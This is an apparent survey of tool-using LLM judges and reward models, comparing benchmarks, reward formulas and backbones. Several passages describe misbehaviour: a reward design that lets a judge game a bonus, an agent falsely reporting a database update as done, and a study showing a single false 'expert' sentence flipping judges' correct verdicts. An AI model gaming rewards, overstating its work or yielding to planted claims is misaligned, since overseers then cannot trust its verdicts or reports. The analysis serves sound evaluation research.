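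Suppose a student solves √(x + 2) = x by squaring both sides to get x + 2 = x², then answers x = 2 and x = −1. Each equation follows from the one before, so a careless forward check might pass the solution. A backward check puts −1 into the original equation and rejects that answer, because the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

Both agents work in three stages. They plan a list of checks, carry out the checks one at a time with up to three Python calls, then review the record and answer true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "true". For best-of-N, Zhang and colleagues average the forward and backward scores.

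A single model plays both agents. For the training data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of many mathematics questions. A language model then produced forward and backward traces, and only traces with the right verdict were kept. The backbone learned to imitate 15,000 of these and was then trained with GRPO on another 50,000 samples. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. As in TIR-Judge, the update excludes tool output.

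For the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose from the same set. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and the problems in Gaokao2023 come from Chinese university entrance exams.

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 72.4% | 51.9% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentV-RL | 79.0% | 57.4% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
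| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 45.2% | 35.6% | 81.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AgentV-RL | 60.6% | 47.0% | 90.7% | 40.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 55.4% | 44.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.2% | 54.3% | 95.4% | 46.7% |

The 25.2-point gain that Zhang and colleagues advertise is over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B on MATH500, an ordinary reward model on another backbone. The 4B verifier gained 6.6 points over its own backbone with a plain judging prompt. It also scored lower on GSM8K than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores every step of a solution and uses no tools. The Llama version gained more over its plain counterpart, 15.4 points on MATH500, perhaps because that counterpart was a much weaker judge of mathematics.

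An ablation separates the Python interpreter from the checking procedure. These results are for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | MATH500, 32 solutions | MATH500, 128 solutions | Gaokao2023, 32 solutions | Gaokao2023, 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backbone | 70.6% | 72.4% | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without tools | 73.2% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with tools | 73.8% | 79.0% | 54.5% | 57.4% |

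With 128 solutions on MATH500, the version without tools accounts for 5.0 of the 6.6 points gained. Python adds the other 1.6, or eight problems. On Gaokao2023, Python's share is larger, at 2.3 of 5.5 points. Python seems to help, but less than planning, checking in two directions and extra training, at least on these problems. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the version without tools or only switched Python off. If they only switched it off, they tested a model that had learned to rely on code without letting it run any, and the ablation may overstate what Python contributes.

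A full AgentV-RL verification takes 8,349 tokens on average, compared with 2,560 for the plain backbone, and 323 seconds instead of 119 in Zhang and colleagues' batch test. Three independent verdicts from the plain backbone would use slightly fewer tokens than one from AgentV-RL, and averaging them might recover some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues show that averaging several verdicts improves AgentV-RL, but they report no such result for the plain backbone.

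The verifier called Python 1.60 times on average when its verdict was right and 1.34 times when it was wrong. This is weak evidence that calling Python helps, because solutions with a lot of arithmetic may be both easier to test with code and easier to judge. About one call in ten ended in a Python error. TIR-Judge-Zero's much lower error rate may be partly due to its penalty for broken code, which AgentV-RL lacks, but the tasks and the ways of counting errors also differ.

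AgentV-RL can also write feedback for the model that produced the solution. On Gaokao2023, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially answered about 37% of problems correctly. After one revision, it reached 75.6% with feedback from AgentV-RL and 64.9% with feedback from plain Qwen3-4B. Both verifiers are newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and part of the benefit may come from a verifier working out the answer and including it in the feedback. More rounds didn't reliably help. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose to 40.0% after the first revision and fell to 33.3% after the second.

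Outside mathematics, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the verifier's true-or-false verdict was correct. On code from LiveCodeBench, AgentV-RL was right 70.9% of the time and plain Qwen3-4B 57.1%. On HotpotQA, where AgentV-RL could search the web, it was right 66% of the time and the plain model 40%. That 26-point gap makes AgentV-RL look better than it is, because the plain model did worse than always giving the more common verdict, which would be right at least 50% of the time.

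### OpenReward: a bonus for searching

TIR-Judge and AgentV-RL have no reward for using a tool as such. OpenReward, the search-using judge for long answers, has one. Hu and colleagues trained it with GRPO on this formula:

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_tool is 1 if the judge selects the right search tool for the task, and λ is 0.5. The total reward for a right verdict is therefore 1.5 with a suitable search and 1 without one. The sign term removes the bonus when the verdict is wrong.

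Hu and colleagues trained other versions to test whether the bonus and the gate were necessary. Without the bonus, the judge wrote shorter traces, avoided searching and lost accuracy. With the bonus but no gate, it searched far too much, because a suitable search received some reward even when the verdict was wrong. Doubling the bonus while keeping the gate made no statistically significant difference.

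TIR-Judge kept using code without a bonus for doing so, so a bonus isn't always necessary. Running a script often answers a question immediately, whereas a search may return nothing useful, and a judge early in training may do about as well by guessing. TIR-Judge was also trained to imitate successful tool traces between rounds of reinforcement learning, a stage OpenReward didn't have.

For training data, Hu and colleagues gave a language model a document and had it write a question about the contents. The model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one. This produced 27,000 pairs from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature without human labels.

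On 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, OpenReward with a Qwen-2.5-7B backbone averaged 91.3% across the three subjects. Hu and colleagues also continued training RM-R1, a text-only judge with the same backbone, on the same 27,000 pairs, which raised its score from 54.2% to 68.0%. This comparison is close to a text-only control, but RM-R1 had already gone through other training, so the remaining 23-point gap may not all come from searching.

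The labels are a bigger concern. On the medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the labels only 33% of the time and GPT-4o 44%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so these strong models evidently often preferred the answer written without the document. They may have been misled by confident fabrication, which OpenReward is meant to catch. But having the document doesn't guarantee a better answer, and a judge trained on thousands of these pairs may partly learn to recognize the style of answers written with a source. Some pairs also contain an obvious clue. For example, one of the weaker answers begins with a statement that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic.

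OpenReward's advantage is much smaller on data from elsewhere. It averaged 78.5% across RewardBench and PandaLM, another set of preference pairs, while the text-only RRM-7B averaged 78.1%. Hu and colleagues also report that OpenReward beat RM-R1 on RewardBench by 77.7% to 68.3%, but Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% there for what appears to be the same RM-R1 model. The prompts or the scoring must have differed, and this 17-point discrepancy makes OpenReward's nine-point lead hard to rely on.

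One published trace also raises doubts about how much the searches matter. The question was how foreign influences had shaped Romanian culture. OpenReward wrote that the first answer was more detailed, then searched Wikipedia, which returned material on Slavic influences. It found this material consistent with the first answer and chose that answer for being more detailed and specific. This choice matched the label. But OpenReward had given the same reason before searching, so it would probably have reached the same verdict without the search.

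### Images, documents and video

Ding and colleagues built ARM-Thinker, a judge for images and long documents. They gave it a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, two that fetch pages from a document, and 19 small programs that test constraints such as word counts. ARM-Thinker keeps numbered copies of the responses and images so that a later tool call can refer to an earlier crop.

In one example, the question asks for the zip code to which a consumer complaint form should be sent. One response gives 89104 and the other 89706. The plain backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finds a Las Vegas address with the code 89104 and picks the wrong response. ARM-Thinker searches the document for the address, receives five pages, and finds on page 5 that the form goes to Carson City, 89706. The judge needed a different page, so reading the first address more carefully wouldn't have helped.

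Video makes the problem worse, since a model can't take in every frame at full detail. *VR-Thinker* (2025) describes a reward model for generated video that fetches more visual evidence as it reasons, instead of receiving everything in the first prompt. A limited memory window keeps the images from filling the model's context. This model, too, learns to fetch evidence through reinforcement learning.

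Ding and colleagues use a different reward in each of two stages. In the first stage, ARM-Thinker earns reward for a correct format and for trying a tool, whatever its verdict. The second stage adds accuracy, with a further bonus when a right verdict follows a successful call. Here is how the second stage compares with the other three formulas:

| Attempt | TIR-Judge | AgentV-RL | OpenReward | ARM-Thinker, second stage |
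|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict after a good call | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Format, accuracy and success bonus |
| Right verdict without a call | 1 | 1 | 1 | Format and accuracy |
| Right verdict after a failed or unsuitable call | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Format and accuracy |
| Wrong verdict after a call | 0 | −1 | 0 | Format and a bonus for trying |

Of the four, only ARM-Thinker rewards a tool call even when the verdict that follows is wrong. Roughly the same incentive led the ungated version of OpenReward to search too much. The risk may be smaller here because the judge can earn the bonus for trying a tool only once per attempt, however many calls it makes. The success bonus requires only that a call succeeded and the answer was right, although Ding and colleagues describe it as credit for tool use that contributes directly to a right answer. A judge that already knew the answer could therefore earn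 it by enlarging an irrelevant corner of the image.

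## Letting the judge inspect the environment

When an agent edits files, changes a database or works in a desktop program, its real output is the state it leaves behind. A text-only judge has only the trajectory, which may not show whether the agent finished the task. A judge with tools can check by opening the files, querying the database, loading the web pages or clicking through the desktop.

### An update that didn't last

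Suppose a shop asks an agent to raise the price of every tea by 10%. The agent lists the 42 teas with their prices and then runs:

`UPDATE products SET price = price * 1.10 WHERE category = 'tea';`

The database returns `UPDATE 42`, meaning the statement changed 42 rows. The agent reports that it has updated all 42 prices, then closes the connection. But the software it used to connect had opened a transaction, and the agent never sent `COMMIT`, the command that makes the changes permanent, so the database discards them.

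A text-only judge sees a correct statement and the right row count. It might notice that there is no `COMMIT`, but some connections commit automatically, and the log doesn't show which kind this was. A judge with access to the database can run `SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE category = 'tea';` and compare the results with the prices the agent listed at the start:

| Tea | Price before | Price requested | Price in the database |
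|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Sencha | 8.00 | 8.80 | 8.00 |

The tea prices haven't changed, so the run fails. The judge still has to choose a suitable query, because counting the teas would return 42 whether or not their prices had changed. If the tea prices had gone up, the judge would also need to check that the coffee prices hadn't.

### From restored state to verdict

The procedure has four steps:

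1. Restore the state. If the original environment is gone, a program starts from the same initial state and repeats the agent's recorded actions in order. *AJ-Bench* does this on a local machine for files and databases, and on a separate cloud machine for each desktop run.
2. Give the judge the task, the trajectory and tools for that environment.
3. Let the judge gather evidence. It makes a call, reads the result and decides what to check next.
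4. Record a verdict of pass or fail.

A replay can differ from the original run. If the replay of the tea example used a connection that commits automatically, the new prices would be in the database and the judge would pass a failed run. A saved copy of the final database would avoid this. Of its desktop tasks, *AJ-Bench* keeps only those that end in the same state each time. It can't restore the web, so it leaves out topics such as shopping and travel, where pages change quickly.

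In one desktop example, the agent had to move a picture to the right side of slide 2. The judge read the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions. The picture's left edge had moved from 364 to 930 pixels, past the slide's centre at about 834. The judge then clicked the picture, confirmed from the status bar that it was on slide 2, and passed the run.

Clicks like these can change the environment, so each judge needs its own copy. *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, starts its GPT-5.5 judge in a fresh process for every case, with a separate workspace and history.

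The recorded verdict can be wrong even when the judge inspects the environment correctly. In one file task, the judge found that the required file didn't exist and wrote that the agent hadn't created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens, or the software that extracts verdicts may have picked up an earlier passage.

Some behaviour leaves nothing to inspect afterwards. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge joins a simulated world as another character and creates situations that test the agent. The judge uses GPT-5.4-mini as its backbone, and the agent uses Gemma-4-31B.

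### The first Agent-as-a-Judge

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the term and tested the idea on coding agents. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Some requirements depend on others; for example, an agent can't plot a model's results before loading the data and training the model. Three open-source agents, all with GPT-4o as their backbone, attempted every task with a limit of 30 minutes.

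Three human experts spent 58 hours deciding which requirements each agent had met. Any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so they spent another 28.5 hours reaching a consensus, which became the reference.

Zhuge and colleagues first built the judge from eight modules, but a version with five worked best. Those five map the project, locate the relevant files, read them, retrieve passages from the trajectory, and decide whether the agent has met the requirement. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse because one mistake led to others. None of the five modules runs the agent's program, so the judge relies on the files and records the agent left.

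The table gives agreement with the consensus when the judges had no trajectory. The second column is the score a judge would get by rejecting every requirement, calculated from the share of requirements the experts accepted.

| Agent under evaluation | Reject everything | LLM judge | Agent-as-a-Judge | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 77.9% | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 55.2% | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
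| OpenHands | 57.1% | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

On OpenHands, the LLM judge did little better than it would have by rejecting everything. Agent-as-a-Judge beat the average expert, even though the experts had an advantage because they had helped form the consensus.

An ablation on OpenHands suggests that most of the gain came from finding and reading the right files. The deciding module alone reached 65.0% agreement. Adding the project map raised this to 76.0%, reading files to 82.2%, and locating the relevant ones to 90.4%. A full evaluation cost about $31 and took two hours, compared with an estimated $1,300 and 86.5 hours for the experts. But the study covers only one kind of work, by three agents with the same backbone.

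### What AJ-Bench tests

*AJ-Bench* covers a wider range, with 155 tasks, 516 labelled trajectories and 60 tools in three domains:

| Domain | The agent's work | Tasks | Trajectories | Judge's tools | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding facts online and citing sources | 61 | 183 | 22 | People for 156 trajectories, a vote of six language models for 27 |
| Data systems | Changing files or a Postgres database | 42 | 229 | 23 | Test scripts, then a manual check |
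| Desktop | Editing presentations, documents and spreadsheets | 52 | 104 | 15 | Test scripts, then a manual check |

The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as SAFE's F1@K. Here precision is the share of the judge's passes that were successful runs, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. Scores range from 0 to 100. In the search domain, the judge checks separate items within each answer, such as one film and its release date.

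Two 2025 backbones, GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, ran the whole benchmark with and without tools. The scores are averages of three runs. The last column gives the score for passing every run, calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Task type | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
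| Wide search | 60.84 | 65.93 | 63.65 | 72.47 | – |
| Deep search | 68.42 | 75.69 | 62.91 | 82.14 | – |
| Files | 60.41 | 67.54 | 60.31 | 72.60 | 62.0 |
| Postgres | 65.52 | 67.30 | 66.31 | 72.70 | 63.9 |
| Presentations | 45.05 | 76.28 | 58.38 | 83.14 | 66.7 |
| Documents | 48.41 | 72.22 | 69.77 | 78.64 | 66.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.36 | 81.89 | 70.12 | 79.71 | 66.7 |
| Average | 59.00 | 72.41 | 64.49 | 77.34 | – |

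Tools raised the average by 13.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 12.9 for DeepSeek. The averages count all seven task types equally, although the document type has 24 trajectories and deep search has 156. Weighting each type by its number of trajectories would make the gain about 9.5 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek.

With tools, GPT-5-mini averaged an F1 of 0.72, the paper's headline figure, and DeepSeek reached 0.77. Judges with these scores still make many errors, since a judge that passes everything scores between 0.62 and 0.67 on the file, database and desktop tasks. A stronger backbone can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

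On presentations, access to the desktop mainly helped GPT-5-mini confirm success. It wrongly rejected 67% of successful runs without tools and 29% with them, while the share of failed runs it passed hardly changed. On Postgres tasks, DeepSeek passed 70% of failed runs without tools and 57% with them. On file tasks, it passed about half of the failed runs with or without tools. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, training would often reinforce failed work.

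The evidence is stronger for some task types than others. For deep search, the 95% confidence intervals with and without tools don't overlap for either backbone. They do overlap for GPT-5-mini on Postgres, so its gain of 1.8 points could be chance. For documents, DeepSeek's interval without tools runs from 45 to 95, too wide to support any conclusion. These intervals come from three repeated runs, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with different tasks.

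### More reasoning and more information

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini with tools averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek averaged 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it. Giving DeepSeek more rounds of interaction helped on every task type tested. The first few extra rounds helped most, and the gains were larger for presentations and documents than for the other task types.

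The researchers also varied how the desktop was shown to the judge, using GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Screenshots alone worked best for documents, while screenshots and the accessibility tree together worked best for spreadsheets. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as the two together. Perhaps a screenshot shows layout better, while the tree gives exact positions. The researchers suspect that redundant information sometimes distracts the judge.

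The scaffold mattered too. When the researchers rebuilt the judge around ReAct's loop of reasoning and actions, DeepSeek's score on presentations rose from 83.1 to 95.2, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 76.3 to 64.9. On wide search, GPT-5-mini with ReAct scored 51.1, almost ten points below its score without tools.

### How far the 13 points generalise

Only two backbones ran the full benchmark as agents, because of the cost. Four more ran on wide search, files and presentations, and tools improved 11 of the 12 results, so the benefit isn't limited to the first two backbones. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dropped from 69.8 to 62.7 on files.

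The benchmark also favours tools by design. The researchers removed search tasks with short, easily checked answers because these wouldn't test a judge's ability to investigate. That is reasonable for a test of investigation, but it means the average gain doesn't apply to ordinary judging. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three broader benchmarks and found uneven gains.

Labels from the vote of six language models are less reliable than those from the scripts or the human annotators. If the six models make the same mistake, a judge that finds the correct answer online will lose marks. This affects only the 27 wide-search trajectories, but wide search counts for a seventh of the average.

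More seriously, the judges with and without tools had different prompts. For desktop tasks, the text-only judge got a short prompt telling it to look for errors. The judge with tools got several pages of instructions, including advice to focus on the result regardless of the agent's method and to check every relevant sheet or slide before failing a run. This advice should reduce wrongful rejections, the type of error GPT-5-mini reduced most on presentations. The comparison holds the backbone fixed, but some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the tools.

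### Finding the evidence and misjudging it

With DeepSeek as the judge, most errors came after it had called a suitable tool. On file tasks, it misread the tool's output in about 56% of its errors and reasoned badly from correct evidence in another 37%. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, and the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge confirmed this and considered whether the task required moving every copy, but accepted the agent's reading as defensible. The test script required every copy to be moved. A person might well have agreed with the judge, so the error is partly due to the task's wording.

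A judge can also find the right answer and then abandon it when told that an expert disagrees. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, added one false sentence to the judge's prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. They tested four backbones on tasks from *AJ-Bench* and two coding benchmarks. The added sentence reversed up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it. In one database migration, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert and marked the run as a failure.

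The Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 judges followed this pattern in 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, according to another model that compared the traces. Some verdicts might have changed on a rerun anyway, though Brown and colleagues reduced that risk by taking the majority verdict of three runs. Developers would do well to keep earlier reviewers' opinions out of the prompt. If a reviewer has raised a concern, developers can ask the judge to check it. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, asking the judge to check for an error influenced it much less than asserting that the error was there.

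### Judging research agents

When an agent writes a research report, there may be no database or file that a judge can check to decide whether the report is good. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges of such agents with 472 pairs. Each pair contains an original trace or report and a copy with one planted fault, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. The 14 LLM judges read the text and score each version separately. A judge succeeds on a pair only if it gives the original a strictly higher score.

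GPT-OSS-120B was the best judge of reasoning faults, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex was best on tool-use faults (54.5%) and on faults in the final report (47.5%). Ties count as failures, so 50% isn't the baseline, and these figures don't mean that the judges preferred the faulty version half the time. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% on reasoning faults, so it must have given the two versions equal scores most of the time, unless it preferred the faulty one. The judges were evidently insensitive to a single fault in a long text.

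Judges detected some faults much more often than others. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, though there were only 11 of these, and 37% of cases where the sources the agent retrieved didn't support a claim. The trace includes what the agent's tools returned, so the judge may already have had the evidence for many of these faults. A judge assessing a final report could get more evidence by opening the cited source, but the study didn't test judges that do this.

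Showing the judge one step at a time helped. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of this gain came from giving the judge the altered step, so it didn't have to find it. Some faults were easier to detect in the whole trace, such as when an agent summarised its results without noticing what was missing. Accuracy fell when the judge had to pick the original from a group with four to seven faulty versions, especially when comparing full traces.

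## Comparing judges on the same backbone and across several

On *AJ-Bench*, tools raised the average scores of both main backbones by about 13 points, but gains are seldom this even across backbones. The same sort of tool can raise one model's agreement and lower another's, which a text-only control on a single backbone can't show.

### Measuring the tool gain

With A for agreement and b for the backbone, the tool gain is

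G(b) = A(b, tools) − A(b, no tools)

The gain belongs to one backbone, one set of items and one judging format. The difference in gain between two backbones is

D(b₁, b₂) = G(b₁) − G(b₂)

If D is positive, tools helped b₁ more than b₂. But b₁ isn't necessarily the better judge, because b₂ may have judged better without tools.

Percentage points can mislead when backbones start at different levels. A judge that rises from 60% to 62% has got rid of 2 of its 40 errors per hundred items, while a judge that rises from 94% to 96% has got rid of 2 out of 6. The share of errors removed takes this into account:

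E(b) = G(b) / (100% − A(b, no tools))

E is 5% for the rise from 60% and 33% for the rise from 94%. A negative E means the judge made more errors with tools.

Xu and colleagues tested three backbones with and without code execution, before any judge training. Their averages on PPE Correctness give these gains:

| Backbone | Format | No tools | Tools | G(b), in points | E(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
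| Qwen3-4B | Pairwise | 60.4% | 60.8% | +0.4 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pairwise | 65.5% | 65.7% | +0.2 | 0.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Pairwise | 74.8% | 78.0% | +3.2 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Pointwise | 60.6% | 59.1% | −1.5 | −3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pointwise | 61.1% | 56.7% | −4.4 | −11.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Pointwise | 61.9% | 67.1% | +5.2 | 13.6% |

In pointwise judging, Qwen3-8B and Gemini score within a point of each other without tools and more than ten points apart with them. D, the difference between their changes in score when tools are added, is 5.2 − (−4.4) = 9.6 points. In pairwise judging, D is only 3.0 points.

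These averages cover five sets of tasks, and the changes differ between sets. Qwen3-8B's pointwise loss comes entirely from the instruction-following set, where it fell from 57.4% to 34.0%. On the other four sets it gained 0.3 points on average. A tie counts as half right in these tests, so a judge that gave every response the same score would get 50%. A score of 34.0% therefore suggests a fault somewhere in the process as well as poor judgement. Qwen3-8B's pairwise gain of 0.2 points is also an average of larger changes, including a gain of 5.0 points on mathematics and a loss of 3.5 on programming.

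The two families also used slightly different tools. Qwen3 used the Python interpreter that Xu and colleagues built for TIR-Judge, while Gemini ran its code on Google's own service, which Google may well have trained it to use. D therefore includes any difference between the tools as well as the difference between the backbones.

### The gain also depends on the test

Here are the pairwise gains of the same three untrained backbones on all six main benchmarks, in points:

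| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | +0.4 | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| IFBench | −3.0 | −8.8 | −0.8 |
| CodeJudgeBench | −5.3 | −5.9 | −0.2 |
| RewardBench | −0.8 | −0.8 | −3.3 |
| RM-Bench | +0.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| JudgeBench | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Code execution helps all three backbones at least a little on PPE Correctness, but 14 of the 15 other results are losses.

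RewardBench shows why the share of errors is worth calculating. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, from 93.4% to 90.1%, but its errors rose by half, from 6.6% to 9.9% of the pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on tool calls, because Gemini sometimes made too many calls and failed to finish. A different limit might therefore have given a different gain or loss with the same backbone and tool.

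Many of the changes are small, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. A developer can judge whether a gain could be due to chance by counting the verdicts that changed in each direction. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, tools correct 120 wrong verdicts and make 88 right ones wrong. The gain is 32 verdicts, or 3.2 points. Its standard error is roughly √(120 + 88) / 1,000, or 1.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.0. If tools had corrected 40 verdicts and made 8 wrong, the gain would still be 3.2 points, but the interval would run from about 1.8 to 4.6. Without both counts, a reader can't tell how wide the interval around a reported gain is.

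### How a lead mixes backbone and method

When a tool-using judge on one backbone beats a text-only judge on another, its lead has two parts:

A(b₁, tools) − A(b₂, no tools) = G(b₁) + [A(b₁, no tools) − A(b₂, no tools)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two backbones' scores without tools. For example, Gemini with tools beats Qwen3-8B without them by 67.1 − 61.1 = 6.0 points in pointwise judging. By this formula, tools account for 5.2 of those points and the backbone for 0.8.

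The lead can also be broken down in the other order. Giving Qwen3-8B the tools first lowers its score by 4.4 points, and then switching to Gemini adds 10.4. The total is still 6.0, but the tools now seem to hurt. The two estimates of the tools' contribution differ by 9.6 points, which is exactly D. So if two backbones respond differently to tools, there is no single correct way to divide the lead between tools and backbone, and the best a researcher can do is publish all four scores.

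TIR-Judge's lead over J1 illustrates the problem with comparing judges across backbones. The 8B version of J1, a text-only judge trained by reinforcement learning, scored 59.2% on PPE Correctness in pairwise judging. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 75.7%, which is 16.5 points higher. But plain Qwen3-8B, with no judge training or tools, already scored 65.5%, which is 6.3 points above J1. Even plain Qwen3-4B scored 60.4%.

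TIR-Judge's training and tools therefore added 10.2 points to its own backbone, not 16.5. The gap between the two untrained backbones is probably wider than 6.3 points, since J1's score includes any gain from its training.

A judge's lead can be larger when the backbones match. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B beat its own untrained backbone by 10.2 points and RM-R1-Deepseek-Distill-7B, which has a different backbone, by 8.8. Xu and colleagues give 8.8 as the top of their range of pairwise leads over baselines of similar size, and 9.9 as the top of their pointwise range. The 9.9 matches the gap between TIR-Judge-Distill 8B (71.0%) and plain Qwen3-8B (61.1%). If that is where the figure comes from, the paper places a pairwise lead over a different backbone beside a pointwise lead over the same one.

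Text-only judges also improve when only the backbone grows. J1 rises from 59.2% at 8B to 72.8% at 70B, RRM from 65.4% at 7B to 75.3% at 32B, and RM-R1-Deepseek-Distill from 66.9% at 7B to 75.6% at 32B. These gains of 9 to 14 points are about as large as the combined gain from training and tools on Qwen3-8B.

### Checking the baselines

To use a results table, readers need to know each system's backbone and who measured its performance. The pairwise baselines and reward models in the PPE comparison come from several sources. A dash means the backbone is unclear from the paper.

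| System | Backbone | Average | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 54.7% | Copied from an earlier paper |
| J1-8B | – | 59.2% | Copied |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | – | 59.8% | Copied |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | 61.2% | Copied |
| RM-R1-Instruct-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | Rerun |
| Think-RM | – | 64.5% | Rerun |
| RRM-7B | Qwen2.5 family | 65.4% | Rerun |
| AgentRM | Qwen3, plus ArmoRM | 65.6% | Rebuilt and rerun |
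| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | – | 66.7% | Copied |
| RM-R1-Deepseek-Distill-7B | A distilled DeepSeek model | 66.9% | Rerun |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | New |

AgentRM is the only rival system here that uses Qwen3, and even that is only partly true. Xu and colleagues copied J1's scores because its models weren't public. That was reasonable, but the copied scores depend on the original prompt, the rules for reading the verdict and the treatment of ties. Papers have reported RewardBench scores 17 points apart for what appears to be the same RM-R1 model, a larger gap than TIR-Judge's lead over J1.

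Copying can also introduce simpler errors. The main results list a pointwise score of 58.5 for J1-8B under PPE Correctness, but the appendix lists the same score under RewardBench, so at least one entry is probably wrong. The paper also labels Think-RM as a 7B model but links to one with "8B" in its name. Neither error changes the ranking, but both would matter to anyone matching the systems by backbone.

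### Porting a rival to the new backbone

Xu and colleagues use the name AgentRM for RewardAgent, the system from *Agentic Reward Modeling* that adds a reward model's score to scores from verification agents. They replaced the model behind the router and agents with Qwen3 but kept ArmoRM as the reward model, so their table lists the system as "8B + 8B".

ArmoRM contributes a score to every comparison, so the port didn't put AgentRM on a single backbone. It may even have held Qwen3 back:

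| Tasks within PPE Correctness | Qwen3-8B alone, pairwise | ArmoRM alone | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 73.8% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| MATH | 80.2% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.3% | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 57.8% | 54.0% | 61.7% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 58.4% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Average | 65.5% | 61.2% | 65.6% |

AgentRM scores no higher than plain Qwen3-8B on average, but the results differ by task. It scores 14.6 points higher on instruction following, where its scripts can test each constraint, and 9.2 points lower on knowledge questions, where it ends up close to ArmoRM. It probably does worse on knowledge questions because plain Qwen3-8B chooses between the two responses itself, while in AgentRM Qwen3-8B only supplies checks, which ArmoRM's score can outweigh.

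TIR-Judge-Zero 8B's 10.1-point lead over AgentRM therefore has at least two sources besides better use of tools: TIR-Judge had 26,000 training examples, and AgentRM's verdict relied partly on a weaker second model, ArmoRM. A cleaner port would replace ArmoRM with a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, or with Qwen3-8B's own scores, though either change would require new weights for the sum. The port is still much better than a copied score, because it uses the same items and runs most of the system on the same model.

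### How much the backbone matters without tools

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the backbone directly in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They treated the Llama 3.x family as the default choice because about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench's leaderboard used one of its models in December 2024. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small dataset each time.

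They trained every backbone in two ways. One used the pairwise ranking loss. The other was regression, in which the model learns to predict people's ratings of a response on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and a weighted sum turns the predictions into one score. The two versions of the data share the same underlying responses. For each backbone and method, they tried ten learning rates. The finished models took RewardBench, and Ahrabian and colleagues compared them within three size groups:

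| Size group | Training | Llama 3.x model | Best model in the group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Pairwise | Llama-3.2-1B, 55.6% | Gemma-2-2B, 69.9% | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Pairwise | Llama-3.2-3B, 56.9% | Qwen2.5-3B, 70.5% | 13.6 |
| 6B and over | Pairwise | Llama-3.1-8B, 68.7% | Qwen2.5-7B, 76.1% | 7.4 |
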